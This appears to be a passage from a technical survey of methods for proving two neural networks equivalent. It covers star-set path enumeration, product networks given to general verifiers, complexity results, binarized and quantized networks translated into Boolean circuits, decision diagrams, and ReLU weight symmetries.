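The tool represents each piece as a star set, the set of all points c + Gα for which the variables α satisfy a list of linear constraints. A layer's weights and biases transform the vector c and the matrix G, and a cut adds a constraint on α. The same α describes the input and both outputs, so the output difference on a piece is (c − c′) + (G − G′)α. This compares the two networks' outputs on the same input. Comparing only their sets of possible outputs would not be enough, because two networks can have identical output sets and still disagree on every input.

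Each unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, though Teuber and colleagues note that the growth usually stays far below this worst case. To avoid some of the cuts, NNEquiv can enclose both sides of a ReLU in one parallelogram and cut only if the proof fails. On nine pairs of networks, this and a few other optimizations reduced the total time from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. However, the parallelograms' errors build up from layer to layer and make stable neurons look unstable. An idealized version that always cut exactly as often as necessary would have taken 635 seconds.

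Neither NNEquiv nor the mixed-integer method was faster on every pair. Four of the nine pairs came from ACAS Xu, a family of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have only five inputs. NNEquiv proved ε-equivalence for all four in 85 to 327 seconds each, while the mixed-integer method reached a three-hour limit on three of them. On digit networks with 64 inputs, the mixed-integer method was faster on four of the five pairs, partly because NNEquiv's linear problems took longer to solve.

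NNEquiv was much better than the mixed-integer method at finding differences. With two minutes per query, it solved 890 of 900 queries with known disagreements, while the mixed-integer method solved 305. The mixed-integer solver has to determine the state of every switch before it has a valid input, whereas every piece in NNEquiv already consists of valid inputs.

Very similar networks can be harder to compare by path enumeration, whereas similar circuits are easier to check for equivalence. If the second network differs only by rounded weights, its neurons cut the region almost exactly where the first network's neurons did, which leaves extremely thin pieces. Teuber and colleagues found that linear solvers become unreliable on such pieces, in one case giving very different maxima for the same problem. They therefore use exact fractions to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it.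 For rounded weights, they recommend a method that bounds the difference between the networks directly.

### Product networks

Eleftheriadis and colleagues also suggested joining the two networks and giving the result to a general verifier, a tool for proving properties of one network. Mo, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe how to build such a product network in *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation*. Each layer contains the neurons of both networks, with zero weights between the two halves so that they can't affect each other. A final layer subtracts the second network's outputs from the first's. If one network has fewer layers, they pad it with layers that pass values on unchanged.

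In the two-neuron example, the product network has four hidden neurons, and its first output is 2h₁ − h₂ − 2h₁′ + h₂′. ε-equivalence means that every output of the product network stays between −ε and ε. General verifiers already check properties of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard language for such properties now allows several networks in one query. Building the product by hand may therefore soon be unnecessary.

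The general verifiers Marabou and α,β-CROWN handle unstable neurons differently. Marabou descends from Reluplex, an SMT solver for ReLU networks that solves the linear constraints first, repairs any ReLU equation the solution breaks, and splits a neuron into its on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, relies on fast bounds. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier computes a linear function that never exceeds the network's output on a box of inputs. If the function's minimum is high enough, the property holds on the whole box. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and checks the smaller boxes, processing tens of thousands at once on a graphics processor. It can also split on whether a neuron is on or off.

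The weakness of a product network is that the verifier bounds its two halves separately. Suppose both halves are exact copies of the two-neuron network. At z₁ = 0, the usual linear bounds allow h₁ and h₁′ each to take any value from 0 to 2/3. The verifier must therefore allow for h₁ = 2/3 and h₁′ = 0, which makes the first outputs differ by 4/3, even though the networks are identical. Splitting on the sign of z₁ in both halves removes the error, but a deep network can have thousands of unstable neurons to split on. Teuber and colleagues (2024) attribute the inefficiency that early work found in product networks to the build-up of such errors. Their tool VeryDiff tracks the difference between the two networks directly, and it was faster than α,β-CROWN on networks with similar weights.

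Product networks remain attractive because they work for any pair of networks that the verifier supports. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used them to test explanations of how a network works. Interpretability researchers look for a small sub-network that accounts for a model's behavior, and they usually test it on sample inputs. They call this sub-network a circuit, although it has no logic gates. Hadad and colleagues joined the full model to a copy in which everything outside the sub-network was set to a constant such as 0. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every input in a region. This is the same as checking ε-equivalence between a network and a pruned version that has not been retrained.

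Their program starts with the full model and tries to remove one neuron or filter at a time, keeping each removal that passes the check. The table compares this with a version that checks each removal on samples only. "Holds throughout" is the share of sampled sub-networks that stayed within the tolerance on the whole region.

| Image task | Time with proofs | Time with samples | Size with proofs | Size with samples | Holds throughout (samples) |
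|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 2,971 s | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 16.5 | 46.5% |
| MNIST (digits) | 612 s | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 12.6 | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 991 s | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 28.9 | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 180 s | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 5.8 | 9.5% |

With proofs, the share is 100% by construction. A few extra components were enough to make the guarantee hold, but finding them took thousands of times longer. The networks were standard benchmarks for verification research, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers remain limited on state-of-the-art models.

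*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies the idea to parts extracted from transformers, the architecture behind language models. An SMT solver looks for an input on which the extracted part and a short symbolic program give different answers. If no such input exists, the solver returns UNSAT, which proves that the program describes that part correctly. The proof covers a version of the network with exact arithmetic, but the network that runs uses rounded floating-point numbers, so the method also tests whether the two versions agree.

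Rounding can also invalidate counterexamples. A verifier may report an input that violates the property by a tiny margin, and the violation can disappear when the real network runs on that input. The organizers of the 2026 competition ran every reported counterexample through a fixed software setup. Ladner and colleagues list at least one wrong answer or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools, including one for α,β-CROWN. An UNSAT answer is harder to check, and they name having verifiers produce proofs as a longer-term goal. Many SAT solvers can already produce a proof that a separate program checks.

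### The worst case is the same for circuits

Deciding whether two ReLU networks are ε-equivalent or Top-1 equivalent is coNP-complete. If they are not equivalent, a short certificate can confirm it, but proving that they are is as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. No known algorithm does this efficiently in every case.

One benchmark in the 2026 competition shows why the problem is hard by turning Boolean formulas into ReLU networks with one input per variable, so that checking the network solves the formula. For a clause such as (a ∨ b ∨ ¬c), the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the bits violate the clause and 0 otherwise. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so a second output can use it to detect inputs that are not bits. A verifier that could check every such network quickly could also solve every Boolean formula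 of this kind quickly.

In 2021, Teuber and colleagues extended this hardness result to checking the equivalence of two networks. Suppose we want to know whether a network N has an input that satisfies certain linear constraints on its input and output. We use N as the reference network and build a changed network that outputs N(x) + e(x). Extra ReLUs compute e(x) from the constraint that x violates most, so that e(x) is at least ε exactly when x satisfies all the constraints. The two networks then fail to be ε-equivalent exactly when a suitable input exists, so a fast equivalence checker would also answer the original question.

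Teuber and colleagues (2024) prove the result for Top-1 equivalence. The predicted class changes only if another score is strictly higher than the old top score, so they first show that checking a single network is still hard when all its constraints are strict. They then build two networks that choose different classes exactly when an input satisfies those constraints. δ-Top-1 equivalence is at least as hard, but the usual argument that differences have short certificates fails because softmax uses exponentials.

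Boolean circuit equivalence is also coNP-complete, because a differing input is easy to check and a formula has a solution exactly when its circuit differs from one that always outputs 0. Worst-case complexity therefore can't explain why engineers routinely prove large circuits equivalent while Z3 failed on a network with ten hidden neurons.

A better explanation is that a solver can rule out many inputs after one failed attempt. If the solver tries a = 0 in the miter for (a AND b) OR (a AND c) and a AND (b OR c), both outputs become 0, so they can't differ. The solver then adds the clause (a), which excludes half of all inputs. This is called clause learning. The new clauses can also describe signals deep inside the circuit.

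SMT solvers learn clauses too, but an on-off choice in a ReLU network tends to have weaker consequences. Declaring one neuron "on" adds a single inequality on the inputs and often leaves the other neurons undecided. A contradiction may appear only after many choices, and a clause that forbids a combination of 15 choices excludes one case in 32,768. With 784 free pixels and ten neurons, it's quite possible that every on-off pattern occurs for some image. If so, the solver can't exclude any pattern without using the constraint on the outputs.

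This may be why the strongest general verifiers depend more on bounds than on learned clauses. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026 use graphics processors to compute linear bounds and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. NeuralSAT, which builds on the search method of SMT solvers, came fourth.

Circuits also contain many pairs of internal signals that are exactly equal. Once a solver has proved a pair equal, a value for one signal immediately fixes the other. Retraining usually leaves only pairs of neurons with similar values, so a value for one neuron doesn't fix the other. For example, weighted sums of 0.005 and −0.005 differ by only 0.01, but the first neuron is on and the second is off.

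## Networks that can be translated exactly into Boolean circuits

Some neural networks compute only with bits, so a circuit checker can handle them without any new theory. Binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, are the best-studied kind. A program can translate such a network into logic gates, build an ordinary miter and pass it to a SAT solver.

### A neuron made of gates

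A binarized neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products. It outputs +1 if the sum is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, logic gates can compute each of these steps. The product of two values is +1 exactly when they are equal, so an XNOR gate (an XOR gate followed by an inverter) computes it. If k of the n products are +1, the sum is 2k − n, so the neuron outputs +1 when k is at least n/2.

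*Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five inputs. Input 0 is a constant that supplies the bias.

| Input | Value | Weight | Product | Value as bit | Weight as bit | XNOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
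| 3 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The products add up to 1, so the neuron outputs +1. In the Boolean version, three XNOR gates output 1, which meets the threshold of 3 (5/2 rounded up), so the circuit also outputs 1.

The weights are fixed after training, so the circuit doesn't need the XNOR gates. XNOR with 1 leaves an input unchanged, and XNOR with 0 inverts it. The constant in the example always contributes 0, so the neuron outputs 1 when at least three of x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and x₄ are 1.

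Boolean formulas can also be translated into binarized networks. In *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Goyal and Dutta (2026) build an OR gate from a neuron with the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 2, which is negative only if all three inputs are −1. With a similar neuron for AND, they turn any Boolean formula into a binarized network of about the same size. Deciding whether a binarized network ever outputs +1 is therefore NP-complete, and equivalence checking for binarized networks is coNP-complete for the same reason as for circuits.

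### Using hardware tools

Cheng and colleagues built a checker for binarized networks almost entirely from existing hardware design tools. Their program writes a module for each neuron in the hardware description language Verilog, connects the modules the way the neurons are connected in the network, and adds a module for the property being checked. The synthesis programs Yosys and ABC convert the whole circuit into clauses, and a SAT solver searches for an assignment that satisfies them.

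They call the combined circuit a miter because it has a single output that should always be 0, but it contains only one network. The property module tests a property of that network's outputs, such as whether some image could score highly both as a priority road sign and as a stop sign. An equivalence check would replace this module with a second network and a comparison of the two networks' outputs. The other steps would stay the same.

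The direct translation could not handle networks with thousands of inputs and neurons, so Cheng and colleagues looked for counts that several neurons could share. In one of their examples, two neurons have the same weights on inputs 0, 2 and 3, so the circuit can count the matches on these inputs once and add the result to both totals. In general, if I neurons have the same weights on J inputs, sharing saves (I − 1) × J counting steps. Finding the best group to share is NP-hard, so the program uses a fast heuristic search. An and-inverter graph also reuses repeated logic, but it would reuse a shared count only if both neurons added the inputs in the same order.

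The table shows their results. The percentage is the score that both classes had to reach, and each query had a 90-minute limit.

| Network | Required score | Answer | Time without sharing | Time with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 18% | SAT | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 60% | SAT | over 90 min | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3 × 100 neurons | 90% | UNSAT | 2 min 5 s | 1 min |
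| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 18% | SAT | 10 min 28 s | 4 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 60% | unknown | over 90 min | over 90 min |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 500 neurons | 95% | UNSAT | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3 × 1000 neurons | 12% to 40% | SAT | out of memory | 9 to 10 min each |

Sharing cut most solving times by more than half and made the largest networks solvable. But all four queries on those networks returned SAT, so the solver only had to find an example. The largest network with a completed proof had three layers of 500 neurons, and sharing made that proof slower.

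Cheng and colleagues suspect that the unsolved query was hard because 60% is close to the score at which the answer changes from SAT to UNSAT. Equivalence queries on very similar networks may be hard for the same reason, since these networks disagree on few inputs, if any.

### Turning real parameters into whole numbers

Binarized networks usually contain some real numbers too. After a neuron adds up its products, a step called batch normalization rescales the result y:

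- z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ

Here μ and σ are a mean and standard deviation from training, and α and γ are learned parameters. The neuron outputs +1 if z is at least 0. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* how to remove these real numbers without approximation. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 exactly when y ≥ μ − σγ/α. Subtracting the bias from both sides leaves a sum of +1s and −1s on the left, which is a whole number, so the threshold on the right can be rounded up to a whole number. If α is negative, the inequality reverses and the threshold is rounded down.

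In their example, a neuron has weights 1 and −1, bias −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1:

- z ≥ 0 when x₁ − x₂ − 0.5 ≥ −0.1 − 2 × 0.1/0.12
- this simplifies to x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1.27
- rounding up gives x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1

The condition fails only when x₁ = −1 and x₂ = +1. The neuron and its batch normalization therefore compute x₁ OR NOT x₂, which takes one OR gate and one inverter.

This is useful for equivalence checking because many changes to the real parameters leave the circuit unchanged. In the example, any γ from 0.024 to just under 0.144 gives the same circuit. But in a ReLU network, changing a parameter usually changes the output slightly for some input.

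The remaining task is to express "at least C of these n bits are 1" in clauses. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter, which introduces a variable r(i, j) that is 1 when at least j of the first i bits are 1. Each variable follows from earlier ones:

- r(i, j) = r(i − 1, j) OR (bit i AND r(i − 1, j − 1))

In Cheng and colleagues' neuron, the bits x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃ and x₄ are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the threshold is 3.

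| After bit | Value of the bit | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last cell is the neuron's output. A counter needs about n × C variables, which is 12 here but about 300,000 for a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392.

The output layer also reduces to counting. The formula compares the scores in pairs to find the top class. Bits with the same weight in both scores cancel, and the comparison becomes a count of the remaining bits.

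Narodytska and colleagues also wrote down the formula for comparing two networks. It has four conditions:

- every pixel of the image x is within its permitted range
- network 1 assigns x to class o₁
- network 2 assigns x to class o₂
- o₁ ≠ o₂

An UNSAT result proves Top-1 equivalence on every valid image, not just those close to known images. The researchers suggest using this check for compressed networks, and for testing whether swapping two preprocessing steps, such as blurring and a geometric transformation, changes the predictions.

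### From robustness to equivalence

Narodytska and colleagues tested only robustness, meaning whether a small change to an image could alter its class. They used 200 images from each of three sets of digits and allowed five minutes per image. On ordinary digits with the smallest permitted change, the SAT solver settled 180 cases and an integer linear solver settled 130. The formulas for all three sets averaged 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses.

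An equivalence formula for all images would probably be far larger than one that lets each pixel change only slightly. Slight changes leave most pixels with the same value after the network binarizes the image, which simplifies the counters. With all 784 pixels free and thresholds near half the number of inputs, the 200 neurons in the first layer would need about 60 million variables, and a second network would double this. A circuit of adders is much smaller, but SAT solvers can usually infer less from adders than from these counters.

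Measurements of equivalence itself are hard to find. Kovásznai, Gajdár and Narodytska list both equivalence and robustness as properties worth verifying in *Portfolio solver for verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2021). In 2022, Eleftheriadis and colleagues described a study of binarized networks as probably the only earlier work on the equivalence of two neural networks, and added that few real applications use binarized networks.

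The closest result to a timing for an equivalence check comes from *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020). They paired a small binarized digit classifier with a larger one and rejected any image on which the two disagreed, so an attack succeeds only if both networks choose the same wrong class. Their solver searched for such an image within a ball around each test image, using a single formula that encoded both networks with a shared input. The average solving time was 0.003 seconds. Searching instead for an image that the two networks classify differently would check Top-1 equivalence on the ball. That check might be slower, and these networks had been specially trained in a way that made them easy to verify.

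### Networks trained as circuits

A logic gate network has no weights after training. Each node is a gate with two inputs, and training determines which of the 16 possible two-input functions it computes. There are 16 because two bits have four combinations and the gate can output 0 or 1 for each. The wiring is random and stays fixed during training.

Ordinary training adjusts parameters in small steps, which is impossible with a choice among 16 gates. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual solution, which is to replace each gate during training with a formula on real numbers (a AND b becomes a × b, for instance) and have each node compute a weighted mixture of all 16 formulas. After training, each node keeps only the gate with the largest weight. This produces a circuit that a hardware checker can read directly. Earlier work has trained such networks to classify digits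 and small photographs.

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, translated logic gate networks into clauses to check fairness and robustness. Their fairness formula contains two copies of one network, whose inputs describe two people who are identical except for an attribute such as gender. A solution is a pair of people for whom the network predicts different classes, with high confidence in the first prediction. An equivalence check would instead give the same input to two different networks, but it would encode each network in the same way.

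The output of these networks also suits equivalence checking. Each class has its own block of output bits, and its score is the number of 1s in the block. Kresse and colleagues define confidence as the winning class's share of all the 1s. Clauses can describe this ratio of two counts exactly, so checking δ-Top-1 equivalence would not require the approximation that softmax requires in ordinary networks.

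The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates, so even the largest had only 900 gates, which is very small for a circuit. They worked on tables of personal data, such as census and credit records. For each network, the researchers searched for the lowest confidence above which it was fair, with a limit of eight hours. The search succeeded for every data set except German Credit, where it ran out of time on most networks with more than 100 gates per layer.

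Most of the difficulty in verification came from counting the output bits. Adding gates to the earlier layers slowed verification only slightly, but enlarging the output layer slowed it much more. On the census data, however, the larger output layer reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 82.6% when the extra gates went into earlier layers.

### Quantized networks with more bits

Most quantized networks use more than one bit per number, often eight. They are still Boolean circuits because the hardware computes with a fixed number of bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, describe a neuron's arithmetic in three steps:

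- multiply the inputs by the weights and add the products and the bias, all as whole numbers
- divide by a power of 2 and round down
- replace negative results with 0 and results above a fixed maximum with that maximum

With a divisor of 16 and a maximum of 63, a sum of 1,000 becomes 62, and a sum of 1,100 is capped at 63. The rounding turns the straight part of the ReLU into a series of steps, so solvers for linear equations lose most of their advantage. Henzinger and colleagues instead use an SMT solver for bit-vectors, binary numbers of fixed length. If its quick search fails, the solver translates the arithmetic into gates and runs a SAT solver.

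The formulas grow quickly with the number of bits. The product of two 6-bit numbers can have 12 bits, and a neuron with 784 inputs may need 23 bits to hold the sum. Shared counts are also much less useful, because two 8-bit weights are equal only about 0.4% of the time if all values are equally common, compared with about half the time for two binary weights. Henzinger and colleagues therefore look for partial overlaps. For example, if one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the circuit can compute 3x once and shift the bits one place to get 6x.

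The robustness tests used a 6-bit digit-recognition network with 52,650 parameters. The improved encoding settled all 99 queries with the smallest permitted change and 56% of those with a change four times as large. The older encoding, with the same SAT solver, settled 93% and 1%. Nearly all of the gain came from calculating each neuron's range in advance and using it to simplify the activation functions by removing cases that could never occur. Reusing logic by sharing multiplications added little. With every improvement, the program solved 318 queries. It solved 316 without the shared multiplications, but only 88 without the simplified activation functions.

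Henzinger and colleagues also proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and researchers believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) showed that verification is NP-complete if the network is already quantized, even when the property refers to individual bits. The earlier hardness result therefore doesn't mean that quantization makes verification fundamentally harder.

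The harder result applies when the number of bits is part of the input and the property can refer to individual bits. The input can specify a million bits in a few characters, but every value in the network then has a million bits. The proof uses these long values to store whole truth tables. This problem does not arise when comparing two 8-bit networks, and checking their equivalence remains in the same complexity class as checking the equivalence of circuits.

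The exact approach is most practical when both networks use few bits. The original network that a quantized network is checked against often uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and Henzinger and colleagues call exact verification of floating-point arithmetic extremely inefficient. These comparisons therefore usually rely on error bounds.

### The price of an exact translation

Binarized networks are generally less accurate than ordinary, real-valued ones. Jia and Rinard compared theirs with earlier results for real-valued networks of the same structure. Both kinds were trained to resist small changes to the image, which tends to lower accuracy on its own. The table gives the results for the smaller of two structures, with the average time to check one image.

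| Task and permitted change per pixel | Accuracy, binarized | Accuracy, real-valued | Time, binarized | Time, real-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 97.4% | 98.7% | 0.016 s | 5.5 s |
| Digits, 0.3 | 94.3% | 97.3% | 0.015 s | 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 2/255 | 46.6% | 61.1% | 0.027 s | 66 s |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 8/255 | 37.8% | 40.5% | 0.033 s | 61 s |

The binarized networks were hundreds or thousands of times faster to check. They lost little accuracy on digits but up to 15 percentage points on photographs.

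This speed came from the solver as well as from binarization. Jia and Rinard modified a SAT solver to handle counts directly instead of breaking them into clauses. For example, if at most five bits in a group may be 1 and five already are, the solver immediately sets the rest to 0. The change made it more than 100 times faster than the unmodified solver.

They also trained the networks to have many zero weights and low counting thresholds. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, penalizing high thresholds reduced the average threshold from 124 to about 2 and the average solving time from 206 seconds to 0.009 seconds. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 54% to 35%, but accuracy under a standard attack rose from 15% to 25%. Narodytska and colleagues also changed the architecture and training to make networks simpler for SAT solvers, but reported no loss of accuracy on the main task (*In Search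 for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*).

These results show that real numbers are not a fundamental barrier to using circuit methods on neural networks. Once the network is Boolean, the miter, the clauses and the solver work unchanged. But the resulting circuits mostly count and add, and circuit checkers perform worst on arithmetic. Two circuits that add the same bits in a different order always give the same total, yet few of their partial sums match.

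An exact translation also doesn't make a retrained network more similar to its original. Suppose retraining flips one weight of a binarized neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of half its inputs. The neuron's output then changes whenever the count from the other 783 bits is exactly one short of the threshold, which happens for about 3% of random inputs. Later layers may cancel the change, but the neuron no longer has an exact match in the other network.

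## Canonical forms and rewriting rules

A SAT solver proves two circuits equivalent by showing that no input makes their outputs differ. There are also two algebraic methods. A program can convert both circuits into a canonical form, a representation that is identical for any two circuits with the same function. Or it can rewrite one circuit into the other using laws that never change the function, such as x AND y = y AND x.

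### Shannon's algebra of switches

In 1938 Claude Shannon described circuits of electrical switches as Boolean formulas. Two switches in series act as AND, and two in parallel act as OR, so an engineer can simplify a circuit on paper. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, model their work on neural networks on Shannon's and give this example:

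- x₃ AND ((x₂ AND NOT x₁) OR (NOT x₁ AND x₂))

Swapping the last two terms makes both sides of the OR identical. The law p OR p = p then removes one of them, which leaves x₃ AND x₂ AND NOT x₁. The new circuit needs three switches instead of five.

Laws like these can connect any two equivalent Boolean formulas. The usual argument goes through a canonical form that lists every input on which the function is 1. For a AND (b OR c), those inputs are 101, 110 and 111, so the formula becomes:

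- (a AND NOT b AND c) OR (a AND b AND NOT c) OR (a AND b AND c)

A fixed set of rules turns any formula into its canonical form, and the result is the same whichever rule the program applies first. To turn one circuit into an equivalent one, the program rewrites both into canonical form, then reverses the steps it used on the second. The canonical form is a list that can have 2ⁿ entries for n inputs, so this method takes no less computation than comparing truth tables.

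### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a canonical form that is often much smaller. Each node tests one input, and the result leads either to another node or to the final output. Every path tests the inputs in the same order. For a AND (b OR c) and the order a, b, c, the diagram has three nodes:

| Node | Tests | If 0 | If 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | output 0 | go to node 2 |
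| 2 | b | go to node 3 | output 1 |
| 3 | c | output 0 | output 1 |

One way to build the diagram is to start with a full tree of seven nodes, which tests all three inputs on every path. If a = 0, the output is always 0, so the program can remove the three nodes on that side. If a and b are both 1, the value of c doesn't affect the output, so the program can also remove the node that tests c on that path. In larger diagrams, the program also merges nodes that test the same input and whose matching branches lead to the same nodes.

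Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that these reductions always produce the same diagram for equal functions, provided the order of the inputs is fixed. The circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c) therefore produces the same three nodes. Practical programs skip the full tree and build the diagram gate by gate, storing all nodes in one shared table. Nearly all the computation goes into this construction, because equal functions end up at the same node and can then be compared in a single step.

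The order of the inputs can greatly affect the diagram's size. One example is a function that is 1 when aᵢ and bᵢ are both 1 for at least one of 20 pairs. If each aᵢ comes just before its bᵢ, the diagram has 40 nodes. If all the a's come first, it has 2,097,150, because it needs a separate node for every pattern of values of the 20 a's. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so programs use heuristics.

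For multipliers, the diagrams grow exponentially under every variable order, as Bryant later proved for a middle bit of the product. Each bit of one number interacts with many bits of the other, so every order separates many of the interacting pairs.

### Decision diagrams for binarized networks

A neuron with binary inputs and a threshold computes a Boolean function, so a decision diagram can represent it. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52. A neuron that outputs 1 when A + B − C ≥ 1 has different parameters but the same four-node diagram, because both output 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and NOT C are 1.

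These networks only multiply their inputs by fixed weights, so Bryant's result on multiplication does not rule out this approach. For whole-number weights, Shi and colleagues give a limit on the diagram's size proportional to n × W, where n is the number of inputs and W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For the simpler case of a binarized neuron that needs at least k matches among n inputs, *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a diagram of roughly k × (n − k) nodes. With 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, that is about 154,000 nodes.

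The growth comes from combining neurons. A diagram for one neuron only has to separate inputs by their running count, but a diagram for a layer may have to separate them by every combination of several running counts. The tool BDD4BNN, which Zhang and colleagues built, produces one diagram per class, containing all the inputs that the network assigns to that class. They tested it on networks that recognize digits in shrunken images. These are the results when the diagrams had to cover every possible input:

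| Input pixels | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | 288 | almost none |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 18,864 | 0.8 s |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25.1% | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27.1% | 152,830,875 | 3 hours |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | none | stopped at 8 hours |

With ten digits, guessing gives about 10% accuracy, so nobody would want to use any of the networks that compiled.

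BDD4BNN could handle more accurate networks, with 784 input pixels and up to 200 hidden neurons, on small regions around an image. On the largest network, regions with up to five changed pixels took about 7 minutes on average. Allowing six changed pixels raised the average to about 3 hours, and the run for one of the ten images timed out. A six-pixel region contains over 300 trillion images but, like other small regions around known images, leaves out most new digits.

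Zhang and colleagues compared their method, BDD4BNN, with an earlier one that learns the diagram by trial and error. The earlier method uses a SAT solver to check whether its current diagram is equivalent to the network, and corrects the diagram using any input on which the two differ. It can need as many of these checks as the final diagram has nodes, so building the canonical form this way requires the equivalence checking that the form might have replaced. It took 403 seconds on a network with 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, for a region of six changed pixels. BDD4BNN took about 3 seconds on a larger network.

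Zhang and colleagues used their diagrams to study robustness and explain predictions, but the diagrams could also be used to check Top-1 equivalence. Two networks that use the same input order are Top-1 equivalent exactly when their diagrams match for every class. If the diagrams don't match, the program can combine them and count the inputs on which the networks disagree. In the robustness tests, BDD4BNN produced exact counts from 5 to more than 1,000 times as fast as NPAQ produced estimates. Of NPAQ's 115 estimates, 26 were off by more than the intended factor of 1.8.

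Shi and colleagues covered all 2²⁵⁶ possible black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels by using sentential decision diagrams, which can be exponentially smaller than binary decision diagrams. Their networks were small and convolutional, with each first-layer neuron taking input from only a 3 × 3 patch. This probably helped keep the diagrams small. The diagram for a network that distinguished 0s from 1s with 98.7% accuracy had 5,900 nodes.

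They also trained two networks to tell 1s from 2s, changing only the random starting parameters. The networks had similar test accuracies, 98.2% and 96.9%, but computed very different functions. Their diagrams had 1,298 and 203 nodes. Averaged over all possible images, it took 11.8 pixel changes to alter the first network's decision and only 3.6 to alter the second's.

More precise weights make compilation harder, because each extra decimal digit makes the whole-number weights, and therefore W, about ten times larger. Shi and colleagues trained single neurons on all 256 pixels to tell 0s from 1s. Keeping one decimal digit of each weight gave 97.8% accuracy, and keeping two gave 98.6%. With five digits, all ten attempts at compilation ran out of memory.

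### Why sorting the neurons is not enough

An ordinary network has real-valued inputs, so it has no finite truth table to compress. An alternative is to look for a standard way to write its weights. The two-neuron network from earlier sections has a permutation symmetry, because swapping its hidden neurons along with their outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways, which is one reason comparing separately trained networks starts with matching their neurons.

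ReLU networks also have a scaling symmetry, because ReLU(3t) = 3 × ReLU(t). We can replace the first hidden neuron, ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1), with ReLU(−6x₁ + 3x₂ + 3) if we also divide its outgoing weights by 3, from 2 and −1 to 2/3 and −1/3. Any positive factor works, so every such network has infinitely many equivalent versions.

A program could remove both kinds of freedom by rescaling each neuron until its largest incoming weight has size 1 and then sorting the neurons in each layer by their weights. The result would be close to a canonical form if ReLU networks had no other symmetries. Zhang and Bölcskei cite a proof that in networks with the activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, all redundancy arises within single layers, from reordering neurons and from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t).

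ReLU networks have more freedom. With ρ as a short name for ReLU, this identity links networks of different depth:

- ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

In the ReLU identity ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1), both sides are 0 for negative x, equal x between 0 and 1, and stay at 1 above that. At x = 3, the left side is ρ(1 − 0) = 1 and the right side is 3 − 2 = 1. The left side needs two hidden layers with one neuron each, while the right side needs one hidden layer with two neurons. Sorting and rescaling can't make them match, because neither changes the number of layers.

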